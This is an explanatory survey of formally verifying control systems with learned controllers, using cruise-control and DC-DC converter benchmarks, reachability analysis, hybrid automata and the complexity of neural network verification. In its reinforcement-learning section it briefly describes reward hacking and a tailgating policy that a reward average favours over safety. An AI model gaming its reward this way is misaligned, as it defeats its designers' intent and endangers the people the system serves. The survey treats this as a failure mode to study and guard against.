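# Formal verification of control systems with learned components: cruise controllers, DC-DC converters and similar loops

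## Control loops, learned controllers and what counts as a safety proof

A control system consists of a physical process and a device that steers it. Examples include a room with its thermostat, a car with the cruise controller that keeps it clear of the car ahead, and a DC-DC converter (a circuit that turns one direct voltage into another) with the chip that holds its output steady. Engineers have traditionally derived the steering rule from equations of the process, and the usual argument that the system is safe rests on that derivation. A neural network trained to do the steering may be faster or more capable, but it comes without the derivation. In formal verification, engineers try to replace the lost safety argument with a mathematical proof that a model of the process, steered by the network, never enters an unsafe state.

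### The feedback loop

Control engineers call the physical process the plant. Its state x is a list of numbers complete enough that, once one knows the inputs to come, the future follows from it. For two cars in a lane the list holds both positions, speeds and accelerations. The controller reads the state and picks an input u, such as an acceleration command, and the plant responds according to a differential equation:

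x'(t) = f(x(t), u(t))

Here x'(t) is the rate at which the state changes at time t. The input changes the state, and the new state determines the next input, forming a closed loop.

A digital controller does not watch the plant continuously. It reads the state at times t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on, one control period δ apart, and holds its output constant in between. If N is the function that the network computes, then

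u(t) = N(x(t_k)) for t_k ≤ t < t_k + δ.

This scheme is called sample-and-hold, and a plant joined to a network in this way is called a neural network control system. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve such loops on which developers of verification tools compare their software every year. The control period is 0.1 seconds for the cruise controller, 0.05 seconds for an inverted pendulum and 1 second for a docking spacecraft.

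The hold can change the result of verification. Three of the four tools in that competition prove that the pendulum's controller meets its requirement. The fourth, immrax, cannot represent the hold, so it treats the network as acting continuously. Its developers found a run of this continuous model that misses the required region. Jiang (2023), in *Verifying AI-controlled Hybrid Systems*, presents the choice of period as a trade-off between safety and computational effort.

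### A thermostat as a hybrid automaton

A system that combines smooth motion of the plant with sudden changes of command is a hybrid system, and is commonly described by a hybrid automaton. *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) introduces hybrid automata with a thermostat example. In the mode Off, the temperature x follows the flow x' = −0.1x and falls; in the mode On, it follows x' = 5 − 0.1x and rises. The room starts at 20 degrees with the heater off. The jump from Off to On is possible once its guard, x < 19, is true, and must happen by 18 degrees because the automaton can stay in Off only while x ≥ 18. Similarly, the heater may switch off above 21 degrees and must do so by 22.

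The gap between "may" and "must" is deliberate. Solving the flow shows that, starting at 20 degrees, the room cools to 19 after about 0.51 time units and to 18 after about 1.05. The heater can come on at any moment between those times, so one starting state has infinitely many possible runs, and a proof has to cover all of them.

Jumps can also change the variables themselves, which Doyen, Frehse and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Hybrid Systems*, call a reset. Henzinger's example is a train on a circular track: 100 metres past the gate, its distance to the gate jumps to somewhere between 1,900 and 4,900 metres, because from then on the model measures the way round to the next approach. (Henzinger's name for the condition on staying in a mode is "invariant condition". That invites confusion, since an invariant is more generally a set of states that the system never leaves once inside.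 The general meaning is the one that matters for safety proofs.)

A neural network control system can be modelled the same way, with a clock added to the state. When the clock reaches δ, a jump resets it to zero and sets the command u to N(x). The plant then flows under the new command.

Sampling changes the range within which the thermostat can keep the temperature. Suppose a digital version switches the heater off at the first reading above 21 degrees and on at the first reading below 19. With one reading per time unit, it may read 20.9 degrees, leave the heater on, and next read about 23.7. With ten readings per time unit, the next reading would be about 21.2. Henzinger's flow equations imply that any control period up to 0.35 time units keeps the room between 18 and 22 degrees.

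### What the network computes and how engineers train it

A feedforward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Layer i multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights W_i, adds a list of constants b_i, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ_i, called the activation function. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) write this as z_i = σ_i(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i) in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. The input z₀ is the state reading, and the last layer's output is the command. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A single ReLU neuron with weight −1 and constant 20 computes max(0, 20 − x). If x is the room temperature in degrees, this is a usable heater command, giving no heat at 20 degrees or above and more heat the colder the room is. The network in the cruise-control benchmark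 has five layers of 20 neurons. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so the same reading always produces the same command.

The simplest way to find the weights is behaviour cloning, in which engineers record what an existing controller does in many states and fit the network to the recordings.

In reinforcement learning, the network, called a policy, learns without a teacher by controlling a simulated plant. After every action, a reward function written by the engineer returns a number, such as 1 for each control period near the set speed and −100 for a collision. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the r's are the successive rewards and γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Over many simulated runs, actions that tended to precede high totals become more likely. Because this objective is an average,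 with the rewards above a policy that tailgates scores higher if tailgating earns half a point more per run and causes one crash in a thousand runs.

Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning. If a spacecraft policy is rewarded only for docking, an untrained policy almost never docks and has almost nothing to learn from, so the engineer also rewards it for getting closer. But if the policy is rewarded for every approach and not penalized for retreating, it can accumulate reward forever by moving back and forth. A standard remedy is to choose a function Φ of the state and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward, where γ is the discount factor. In the discounted sum over an endless run with a bounded Φ, these terms cancel except for −Φ(starting state), which no action can influence, so the optimal policy does not change. This kind of shaping preserves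 the engineer's objective but adds no guarantee of safety. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists reward hacking, where a policy earns high reward in a way its designer did not intend, among the reasons learned robot policies turn out to be unsafe.

Engineers often use learned controllers for their speed. Model predictive control, a widely used method, uses the plant's equations in every control period to search for the best sequence of inputs over the next few seconds, then applies only the first input. It handles constraints well, but it has to finish an optimisation before each deadline. A network trained to imitate it replaces the search with a fixed number of multiplications and additions. One of the benchmarks that Sasaki and colleagues use, a simple car model, has a controller with a single hidden layer of 500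 neurons, trained to imitate a predictive controller. Manganaris and colleagues report that Meng and Fan took a similar approach in 2023, using a model to predict whole action sequences directly, which made real-time operation possible. Manganaris and colleagues also describe learning as a way to handle settings where the equations are unknown or too complex, or where the controller sees only part of the state.

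### Safety, reach and reach-avoid

A safety property requires the system's state x(t) to stay within a given set of allowed states for every starting state in an initial set X₀ and every time t in the period of interest. In the cruise-control benchmark, the gap to the lead car must stay above a speed-dependent safe distance for five seconds after the lead car brakes. A car that never moves satisfies many safety properties, so engineers also state reach properties, which require every run to enter a goal set within a given time. The car model with the 500-neuron network must reach a small box of positions, headings and speeds within ten seconds, even when a small bounded disturbance affects its acceleration.

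Reach-avoid properties combine the two. In the navigation benchmark, a robot starts near the point (3, 3) and must be within half a unit of the origin in each coordinate after six seconds. It must also avoid an obstacle that fills the square from (1, 1) to (2, 2) and blocks the direct route.

All of these claims say "for every starting state". That phrase separates the kinds of evidence an engineer might offer.

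### Four strengths of evidence

Testing gives the weakest evidence of safety. If an engineer simulates ten thousand runs of the cruise controller and sees no collision, that shows safety only for those ten thousand starting states, out of infinitely many, and only as far as the simulator is accurate. Liu and colleagues note that networks that do well on a large sample may still fail on new inputs. Falsification, which can be more effective than random sampling, searches for a concrete run that violates the property, typically by steering the simulations toward ever smaller safety margins. A violating run shows conclusively that the property fails, but if the search finds none, untested starting states could still be unsafe, however long the search ran.

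Random testing can give a statistical bound on the probability of a violation. Suppose the starting states are drawn from a fixed probability distribution and N independent runs all pass. If the true probability of a violation were p or more, the chance of this result would be at most (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.001, that chance drops below 5 percent at about 3,000 runs, so 3,000 clean runs support a violation probability under 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Much lower probabilities require far more testing. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) uses New York's taxis as a baseline, which had seven critical crashes in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. Showing with 60 percent confidence that a self-driving fleet does no worse takes 122.8 million miles without a critical crash. By the same formula, 95 percent confidence takes about 400 million.

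Violations can still occur under such a guarantee. They should be rare, but there is a small chance that the sample happened to contain too few of them and they are not rare. The guarantee also depends on the sample matching the distribution of states in use. Koopman and Wagner assume representative testing and faults that occur independently at random, and they call their figures optimistic. A fixed network fails in the same states every time, so if those states are common on the road but scarce in the sample, the computed bound does not apply on the road.

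A proof for a bounded time does not use probability. The verifier computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the loop can reach from X₀ at any moment up to a horizon T, and checks that this set stays within the allowed states. If it does, no start in X₀ can lead to a violation within the horizon, which for the cruise controller is five seconds, or fifty decisions of the network. The proof does not rule out a collision after five seconds or from a start just outside X₀. The initial sets in the benchmarks can also be small. The cruise-control proof, for example, covers only following cars that start at speeds between 30 and 30.2.

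No computation can follow a system forever, so a proof for unlimited time usually relies on an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. For the sampled thermostat with a control period of 0.35, the temperatures from 18 to 22 form such a set. If the heater is on and the reading is at most 21, the heater stays on and the room ends the period just under 22. If it is off and the reading is at least 19, it stays off and the room ends above 18.3. After a reading that triggers a switch, the temperature moves back toward the middle. A temperature that starts a period in the set therefore stays there throughout and starts the next period there too, so checking one period is enough to prove the result for all time. For plants with many variables, engineers look for a certificate, a function that proves such a result if it meets certain checkable conditions. Manganaris and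 colleagues describe the barrier function, which is negative in the safe region and whose conditions guarantee that the system never crosses into the region where the function is positive.

Even this proof does not rule out failures that start outside the invariant or result from an inaccurate model. If the real heater is stronger than in the model x' = 5 − 0.1x, the room can exceed 22 degrees even though the proof is valid. For many learned controllers, nobody finds an invariant. Engineers can then leave the network unverified and add a shield, a component that permits only actions after which safety can still be maintained.

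### Verified, falsified, unknown

A verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Verified" means it has proved that the system meets its specification, "falsified" means it has found a run that violates the specification, and "unknown" means it has done neither.

Part of the reason is that the safety question is undecidable for hybrid automata in general, as Doyen and colleagues recount, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every automaton and always finish. It is undecidable even for rectangular automata, whose flows only restrict each variable's rate of change to a fixed interval. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones. If this set stays within the allowed states, so does the real system, but if it extends beyond them, the system may be safe or unsafe. For example, if the thermostat's temperatures range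 from 18 to 22 but a tool encloses them in the interval from 17.6 to 22.3, the tool cannot confirm the limits even though the thermostat respects them.

A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe. Liu and colleagues call it complete if it never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that doesn't exist. A verifier that over-approximates can be sound but is generally incomplete, which is a reasonable trade-off where safety is at stake. Papers define soundness slightly differently. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* allows a sound solver to answer "violated" when only its over-approximation leaves the permitted set, whereas *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine. The latter calls methods "probably sound" if they are unsound in general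 but correct with high probability. Statistical guarantees belong in this category. A method that is sound in theory may also be unsound as implemented. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) warns that the solvers behind some supposedly sound and complete methods may use heuristics that break soundness.

A falsified verdict can also be wrong. An ordinary simulation rounds its numbers and approximates the differential equation, so it may show a safety violation where none exists. When the tool CORA finds a violation in simulation, it recomputes that run with guaranteed bounds before it reports a falsification.

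An "unknown" result means that the tool could not settle the claim, though it is most commonly misread as "probably unsafe". In the 2026 competition, JuliaReach could prove that a quadrotor climbs to its target altitude and stays there only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide as those specified. CORA proved the full claim in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach proved it in just under an hour after splitting the initial set into 1,024 pieces. The controller therefore met the specification, and JuliaReach had failed because its enclosure was too loose. For the docking spacecraft, simulations look safe but CORA and JuliaReach both return "unknown", and Sasaki and colleagues list the benchmark as unsolved as of 2026.

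## The cruise controller and the DC-DC converter as test problems

A car that follows another car and a DC-DC converter are especially common among the shared test problems for verification tools. Both can be described in a few lines of mathematics, and engineers understand them well enough to judge whether a tool's answer makes sense. The cruise controller has two versions, though, and a method that works on one may not work on the other.

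### The ARCH-COMP cruise controller

An adaptive cruise controller holds the speed that the driver has set until a slower car appears ahead, and then keeps its distance. ARCH-COMP, the competition on which Sasaki and colleagues report, uses a version with a lead car and a following car, the "ego" car. Each car has a position x, a speed v and an acceleration a, which gives six equations:

x_lead' = v_lead

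v_lead' = a_lead

a_lead' = −2a_lead + 2c_lead − 0.0001 v_lead²

x_ego' = v_ego

v_ego' = a_ego

a_ego' = −2a_ego + 2c_ego − 0.0001 v_ego²

Here c is the commanded acceleration. After a new command, the car closes 63 percent of the gap between its current and commanded acceleration within half a second, but only 18 percent within one control period of 0.1 seconds. The v² term is air drag, which reduces a car's acceleration by about 0.045 m/s² at 30 m/s. It is the only nonlinear term in the plant, so nearly all the nonlinearity in the loop comes from the network.

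The network receives five inputs: the set speed (30 m/s, or 108 km/h), the desired time gap to the lead car (1.4 seconds), the ego car's speed, the distance between the cars and the difference between their speeds. The set speed and time gap are fixed during a run, so only three inputs vary. The network outputs the command c_ego. It has five layers of 20 neurons, with fewer than 2,000 weights and biases in total, and is used for a task that engineers would otherwise handle with model predictive control.

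At the start of the test both cars are driving safely. Then the lead car receives the braking command c_lead = −2, and for the next five seconds the distance must satisfy

x_lead − x_ego ≥ 10 + 1.4 v_ego.

The formula is much stricter than a check for collisions, which is how Sasaki and colleagues describe it. A car travelling at 30 m/s violates the formula even with 51 metres of clear road ahead, so a "falsified" verdict need not mean a crash.

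The cars start at least 26.72 metres farther apart than the rule requires. The lead car starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road and the ego car between 10 and 11, so they are 79 to 100 metres apart. The ego car's starting speed is at most 30.2 m/s, so the required distance is at most 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52.28 metres. The lead car also starts faster, at 32 to 32.2 m/s, so the gap widens for more than a second before it begins to shrink.

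The equations imply that a follower with no controller could pass. If the ego car starts as close as allowed and holds 30.2 m/s, then after five seconds the lead car has slowed to just under 23 m/s, but the gap is still about 67 metres, 15 metres more than the rule requires. The gap becomes too short only after about 6.6 seconds, and the cars collide after about ten. To break the rule within the five-second horizon, the network would have to accelerate the ego car at roughly 0.9 m/s² throughout.

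So the proof shows only that the network makes no serious mistakes, not that it drives well. The difficulty is keeping the verifier's over-approximation tight. The verifier has to propagate a set of states, in which the lead car's position alone varies by 20 metres, through fifty decisions of the network, and the accumulated error must not exceed the spare distance.

### The Aalborg cruise game

A research group at Aalborg University in Denmark uses a cruise-control problem with a different difficulty. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, describe a car that must follow another as closely as possible without crashing, while either car may accelerate, keep its speed or slow down as it likes. If we leave out engine lag and drag, the motion needs only three equations:

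d' = v_front − v_ego

v_front' = a_front

v_ego' = a_ego

where d is the distance, and each car holds its chosen acceleration until its next choice. Three variables also fit the grid that the group lays over the states: halving the width of a cell multiplies the number of cells by eight, from 190,000 to 1.5 million.

These equations are linear and easy to solve. The problem is hard because the front car's behaviour isn't fixed in advance. A safe strategy has to prevent a crash for every sequence of actions the front car could take, over unlimited time. The front car can also drive backwards. When the ego car is standing still and the front car is very close, or is reversing towards it at speed, the ego car has to reverse.

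The ARCH-COMP verifier checks a network that is already trained, whereas the policy in the game is still learning and earns more reward the closer it follows the front car. If both cars travel at 20 m/s with equal brakes and the follower reacts one second late, the gap shrinks by 20 metres before both have stopped. A policy that keeps a 21-metre gap is therefore safe and earns more reward than one that keeps 30 metres. A 19-metre gap earns even more until the front car brakes hard and the cars collide. The best safe behaviour is right at the edge of the unsafe region, which makes the game a good test for methods that restrict what a policy may do while it learns.

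The game dates back at least to *Safe and Optimal Adaptive Cruise Control* (Larsen, Mikučionis and Taankvist, 2015). Larsen (2017) splits it into two problems. The first is to find a strategy under which the ego car never crashes, whatever the front car does. The second is to find, within that strategy, the behaviour that takes the ego car as far as possible without overtaking. Optimisation therefore chooses only among safe actions, and a shield restricts a learned policy in the same way.

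Brorholt and colleagues say that people "carefully designed" the safety strategy in earlier studies of this model, and that their own method needs no such effort. But programs did part of the earlier work. Aalborg University's web page *Safe and Optimal Cruise Control* describes a safe controller that a program synthesised with symbolic techniques and then tuned for maximum progress with statistical ones. Another earlier method over-approximated what the cars could do by stepping whole sets of states forward in time. People presumably put their effort into finding a form of the problem that such programs could handle.

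In *Learning a Safety Verifiable Adaptive Cruise Controller from Human Driving Data*, Lin, Verwer and Dolan (2019) study a learned controller following a lead car that may drive in any way its speed and acceleration limits allow. The controller imitates human drivers, but it is a hybrid automaton with a linear driving rule in each mode, so the reachability tool SpaceEx can analyse it directly. This controller can crash, partly because it brakes too gently. One rule fitted to the human data decelerates at less than 2 m/s² even when the car is closing at 33 m/s, although the brakes can deliver 4 m/s². Lin and colleagues then added a mode that brakes whenever the follower would need less than a set time (two seconds in the motorway example) to reach the lead car's present position. They used SpaceEx to prove that the controller with this mode is free of collisions. The ARCH-COMP scenario could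 easily miss a weakness of this kind because it has a single gentle braking command and a five-second horizon.

### The boost converter

A boost converter raises a voltage. Its main parts are an inductor (a coil that stores energy when current flows through it), a capacitor that holds the output voltage, a diode that lets current pass in only one direction, and a switch. The state is the inductor current i and the capacitor voltage v. Brorholt and colleagues use an industrial example that raises 10 volts to 15. The output must stay within half a volt of 15, and the controller should switch as rarely as possible.

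Two laws of circuit theory give the equations. The current through an inductor changes at a rate equal to the voltage across it divided by its inductance L. The voltage of a capacitor changes at a rate equal to the current into it divided by its capacitance C.

When the switch is closed, the inductor lies directly across the source, so it sees the full input voltage V_in. The diode blocks, and the load, a resistance R, draws its current v/R from the capacitor alone:

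i' = V_in / L

v' = −v / (RC)

When the switch is open, the inductor's current flows through the diode to the capacitor and the load. The inductor now sees the difference between the input and output voltages:

i' = (V_in − v) / L

v' = i / C − v / (RC)

The share of time for which the switch is closed is the duty cycle D. In a steady rhythm the inductor current must end each cycle where it began, so its gains and losses have to cancel. If we treat v as constant at V over one short cycle, this means

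D · V_in + (1 − D)(V_in − V) = 0,

which gives D = 1 − V_in/V. For 10 volts in and 15 out, D = 1 − 10/15 = 1/3. Tatkare, Topcu and Johnson (2026), in *Flatness-based Neural Network Control of DC-DC Converters*, give the same formula, and their expression for the average current, V²/(R · V_in), comes to 0.75 amperes for a load of 30 ohms. The power balances: 10 volts at 0.75 amperes is 7.5 watts, and so is 15 volts across 30 ohms.

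The converter needs a clever controller even though the answer is always one third, because the formula describes an average and the circuit never rests at it. With the switch left closed, the output falls towards zero and the current grows until a component burns out. With the switch left open, the output settles at 10 volts. Only constant switching between the two positions keeps the output near 15 volts. A proof therefore has to follow the state through endless changes between two sets of equations. There may also be a third mode, because the diode stops the inductor current from reversing. If the current falls to zero while the switch is open, it stays at zero and the capacitor discharges alone.

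This is harder if the controller should also switch rarely. The capacitor drains while the switch is closed, so the switch can stay closed only as long as the output remains between 14.5 and 15.5 volts. With a load of 30 ohms and a capacitor of 20 microfarads (the size that Tatkare and colleagues simulate), the output falls through the whole band in 40 microseconds. At 15 ohms it takes 20 microseconds. A switching pattern that is safe for one load can therefore break the limits for another, and the load may change when someone plugs in or turns on a device. The controller also has to adjust the current, because the required average doubles when the resistance halves.

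The boost converter's output voltage also moves in the wrong direction at first. If the output is low and the inductor carries too little current, the controller has to close the switch to build up the current, and the output falls further while the switch is closed. If the controller opens the switch whenever the voltage is too low, the output can get stuck near 10 volts. To stay safe, the controller has to account for the effects of its actions over several steps, not just on the next voltage reading.

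Many engineers avoid the jumps by averaging. In the averaged model the duty cycle u becomes a continuous input between 0 and 1:

i' = V_in / L − (1 − u) v / L

v' = (1 − u) i / C − v / (RC)

Setting u to 1 or 0 gives the equations for the closed and the open switch. At u = 1/3 the averaged model does have a resting point at 15 volts, which makes it far more convenient for design and training. But it leaves out the ripple, the small rise and fall of the voltage in each cycle, so an averaged voltage of 15.4 volts looks acceptable even if the actual voltage peaks at 15.7.

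### Converter benchmarks without learning

Verification researchers first studied converters without neural networks. Beg, Davoudi and Johnson (2017), in *Reachability Analysis of Transformer-Isolated DC-DC Converters*, cite car recalls as motivation for their work. Toyota recalled around 700,000 Prius cars in 2014, mainly because of an error in how a boost converter and its control software worked together. Failures of an inverter, which turns direct current into alternating current, led to another recall of more than 100,000 cars.

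The simplest plant in this family is the buck converter, which lowers a voltage. Its ideal duty cycle is V/V_in, the output voltage divided by the input voltage, and raising the duty cycle increases the output voltage from the start. A buck-boost converter can raise or lower a voltage, and it reverses the polarity at the output. Beg and colleagues add two isolated circuits, in which a transformer separates input from output so that they have no direct electrical connection. The flyback converter is an isolated buck-boost converter, and the forward converter is an isolated buck converter.

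The flyback model runs on a 12-volt supply and has two modes, with a clock that times the switching. The forward model runs on 100 volts and has three state variables, because it includes the transformer's magnetising current. It has five working modes, because each of the two currents can fall to zero while the switch is open. A sixth "error" mode covers duty cycles above one half, which the circuit cannot sustain.

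To account for variation in real components, Beg and colleagues' benchmark let the flyback converter's input range from 11.9 to 12.1 volts, its duty cycle from about 0.45 to 0.5 and its switching period from 19.96 to 20.04 microseconds, one at a time. For each variation, they used SpaceEx to compute an over-approximation of the reachable states. With nominal values and a fixed switching schedule without feedback, the flyback converter settled into a steady cycle within 5 milliseconds and the forward converter within 100 microseconds. The forward converter settled within 50 microseconds under hysteresis control, which responds to voltage the way a thermostat responds to temperature.

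The oil pump, another industrial case that Brorholt and colleagues use, also has an on/off switch. The pump feeds a tank from which a machine draws oil in a pattern that repeats every 20 seconds, with a random deviation because the exact consumption is unknown. The volume has to stay between a minimum and a maximum, preferably near the low end to reduce wear. Once the pump is switched off, it has to stay off for two seconds. If the tank is low and the machine is about to draw heavily, that can be long enough for the volume to fall below the minimum. The right decision depends on both the volume and the moment in the 20-second pattern, so the controller needs both as inputs.

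### Learned controllers for converters

Formally verified neural or reinforcement-learning controllers for DC-DC converters are rare, and none seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The main example is *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022), which proved the stability of networks that control a converter with a 5-volt output.

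Schwan and colleagues started with a predictive controller that keeps the converter stable even if its duty cycle is off by up to 0.1 at every step. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons on 5,000 of that controller's decisions. They then searched for the network's largest error anywhere in the controller's working region, instead of taking the usual step of measuring its average error on fresh examples. Because a ReLU neuron is either active or inactive, they could describe the network exactly with linear constraints and one yes-or-no variable per neuron. They described the predictive controller in the same way and used an optimisation program to find the state where the two disagree most. The largest disagreement was 0.073. This is below the 0.1 that the original controller tolerates, so its stability guarantee also holds for the network.

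The result holds for a linear model with two states, fixed time steps and no switching. Schwan and colleagues acknowledge that the network's error takes up most of the allowance of 0.1, which designers would normally reserve for the distortion that switching causes. Only 0.027 is left for everything else. The plant is also easier than a boost converter. In their model a higher duty cycle raises both current and voltage at the next step, and the numbers fit a buck converter with an input of about 15 volts.

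A second controller from the same work did run on a physical converter. It made 10,000 decisions per second on an inexpensive microcontroller, took at most 27.5 microseconds for each, and brought the output to its target in 2.33 milliseconds. Schwan and colleagues also proved this controller stable, but only for the model without disturbances. Its largest deviation from the predictive controller was 0.24, far too large for the robust argument to apply. Its proof is therefore weaker than the first controller's, but the result still improves on earlier work. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems*, a 2023 tutorial that works through the same converter, notes that an earlier network ran successfully on real hardware with no guarantee of stability or of respecting the limits.

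Recent work has produced more capable networks without such proofs. Tatkare and colleagues calculate ideal trajectories from the averaged equations and train networks to reproduce the duty cycle from the current, the output voltage, the input voltage and the load. Their network for a boost converter that raises about 15 volts to 35 has 42,497 parameters. Its mean squared error on test data is 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, so the duty cycle is typically off by about 0.005. A proof like the one from 2022 needs a limit on the error in every state, and this figure, though much smaller than 0.073, is an average over samples.

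In simulation, the networks for buck, boost and buck-boost converters all recover when the input voltage and the load change at the same time. Tatkare and colleagues leave formal stability guarantees and real-time operation to future work. In *Learning Higher Order DC-DC Converter Control from Inversion* (2026), the same three researchers treat the more complex Ćuk, zeta and SEPIC converters and again leave formal guarantees to future work.

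Brorholt and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies for the switching boost converter itself, in the 10-to-15-volt example. The policies run behind a shield built from simulations, which supports a statistical guarantee, a weaker assurance than a proof. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that automates the method but still relies on sampling.

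### What each plant tests

When one car follows another, braking nearly always makes the car safer. It widens the gap and, under the ARCH-COMP rule, also reduces the distance the car has to keep. A supervisor can therefore override the network with full braking, as long as it does so early enough. The converter has no such action, because holding the switch in either position for long takes the output voltage outside its allowed band. Its supervisor has to keep choosing the right switch position at the right time for as long as the converter runs.

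The cruise control problem adds a second decision-maker, the front car. In the Aalborg game, the front car's earlier choices determine its current speed, and the follower has to be ready for any choice it makes later. A changing load on the converter is easier to handle because it affects only one number in the equations. The ARCH-COMP version of the cruise controller removes the difficulty of a second decision-maker by fixing the front car's command. Of the three problems, it best isolates how well a tool analyses a trained network, because the plant is almost linear and most of what is hard to bound comes from the network.

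The two plants also run at very different speeds. Fifty control decisions cover five seconds of driving, which is a good part of a braking manoeuvre. A converter that makes 10,000 decisions per second gets through fifty in five milliseconds, which is long enough for it to start up and settle, but an hour of operation takes 36 million decisions. A proof with a fixed horizon is therefore much less useful for a converter than for a car, and a useful guarantee for a converter almost has to hold for unlimited time. The short control period does help the verifier in one way, because a network that must compute its output within a tenth of a millisecond on a cheap chip has to be small.

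## Why a learned component makes the loop hard to verify

Even a small network can make a control loop hard to verify, but much of the difficulty comes from the plant and the feedback, and would remain if an engineer replaced the network with a hand-written rule.

### What undecidability rules out

Hybrid systems were hard to verify long before they contained neural networks. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) examines which classes of hybrid automata have an algorithm that can always decide whether an automaton is safe. Safety is decidable if the only continuous variables are clocks, but adding a single stopwatch, a clock that the automaton can pause, makes it undecidable. Variables that change at other rates are allowed only under strict conditions, one of which is that a variable must receive a new value every time its rate of change switches.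 Physical plants violate this condition. When a heater comes on, the room temperature continues from its current value, as does the inductor current when a boost converter's switch opens.

Still, the thermostat took only a few lines to solve. An undecidability result applies to a whole class of systems and doesn't determine how hard any particular one is.

*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves a similar result for loops with ReLU networks. The proof uses a two-counter machine, a minimal computer that stores two whole numbers and can add one, subtract one, or jump to another line of its program if a number is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it eventually stops. The proof builds a network that takes the current line and the two numbers as inputs and outputs their values after one more instruction. The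 plant simply returns the network's output as the next state. If the "unsafe" states are those in which the program has reached its last line, the loop is safe exactly when the program never stops. No algorithm can therefore decide safety for every such loop, even when the network has only six hidden layers and the loop has a single starting state.

This construction needs unlimited time and numbers that can grow without limit. Real speeds and distances are bounded, but bounds alone do not make the problem decidable. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows how to simulate any computer with a network that has at most four neurons per layer and four state variables between 0 and 1. The digits of the state variables store the computer's memory.

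A time limit makes the problem decidable for the repeated networks that Bournez and colleagues study, but its difficulty depends on how one measures the limit. If the effort is measured against the number of steps, as is natural for the cruise controller's fifty decisions, the problem is NP-complete. If the effort is measured against the number of digits in the step count, which is only eight for the converter's 36 million decisions per hour, the problem is NEXP-complete and far harder.

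Schilling and Zimmermann also give a procedure for plants that follow a linear rule in each of several modes, which is enough to express the dynamics of a cruise controller. If the loop can reach an unsafe state, the procedure detects this after finitely many steps, but it runs forever on a safe loop and so cannot prove safety.

### A single decision of the network

Verifying even one decision of a ReLU network is NP-complete. It means determining whether any input within given linear limits produces an output within other given limits, for example whether the network ever commands acceleration in a state where it should brake. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one in polynomial time in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

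Katz and colleagues published a proof of this in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange repaired gaps in it in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). The proof uses ReLU neurons to encode logic puzzles. For inputs that are 0 or 1, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) equals 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it computes "or". An algorithm that could quickly verify every network could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle.

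The same proof shows that the difficulty comes from the number of combinations of active and inactive ReLU neurons. Once we fix whether each neuron is active or inactive, the network is a linear function and the question becomes a linear program, which computers solve in polynomial time. But the cruise-control network has 100 ReLU neurons, so there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. If only a limited number of neurons can switch, the whole problem takes polynomial time.

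Sälzer and Lange found that verification is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends this result to every input region with nonzero volume. Smooth activation functions do not make verification easy in general either. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Verisig* that verification is decidable for networks with one hidden layer under mild conditions. For deeper networks, their proof depends on Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem in number theory. Bournez and colleagues show that for common smooth activations the problem is NP-complete at width 6, even if the verifier may ignore small violations.

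Tools can avoid the exponential run time by accepting approximate answers. Ivanov and colleagues compared two methods on sigmoid networks of growing depth, at similar levels of approximation. Run time grew exponentially with the number of layers for an optimisation with yes-or-no variables, and only linearly for their own method, which computes an enclosure of the network's outputs layer by layer. But this enclosure is wider than the true set of outputs, and in a loop the analysis of the next decision starts from that wider set.

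### How errors compound in the loop

Consider a plant with one state variable and the rule

x_next = x + u, with u = −0.5x.

Substituting u gives x_next = 0.5x. If x starts between −1 and 1, its range of possible values halves at every step, and after ten steps that range is about −0.001 to 0.001.

Now suppose that a verifier analyses the controller separately and keeps only the range of its output. From x in [−1, 1] it concludes that u lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. It then adds the two intervals and obtains [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state. This result is sound, but it includes the case x = 1 and u = 0.5, which cannot occur, because the controller outputs −0.5 when x is 1. The verifier has forgotten the link between x and u. At the next step it makes the same mistake with a larger interval, so its enclosure grows by a factor of 1.5 each time:

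| Step | True interval | Computed interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 |
| 5 | ±0.031 | ±7.6 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±57.7 |

A controller that brings the state almost to zero thus appears to let it diverge. Even small errors compound over a long horizon. If each step widens the enclosure by an unnecessary 5 percent, the enclosure is more than eleven times too wide after the cruise controller's fifty decisions.

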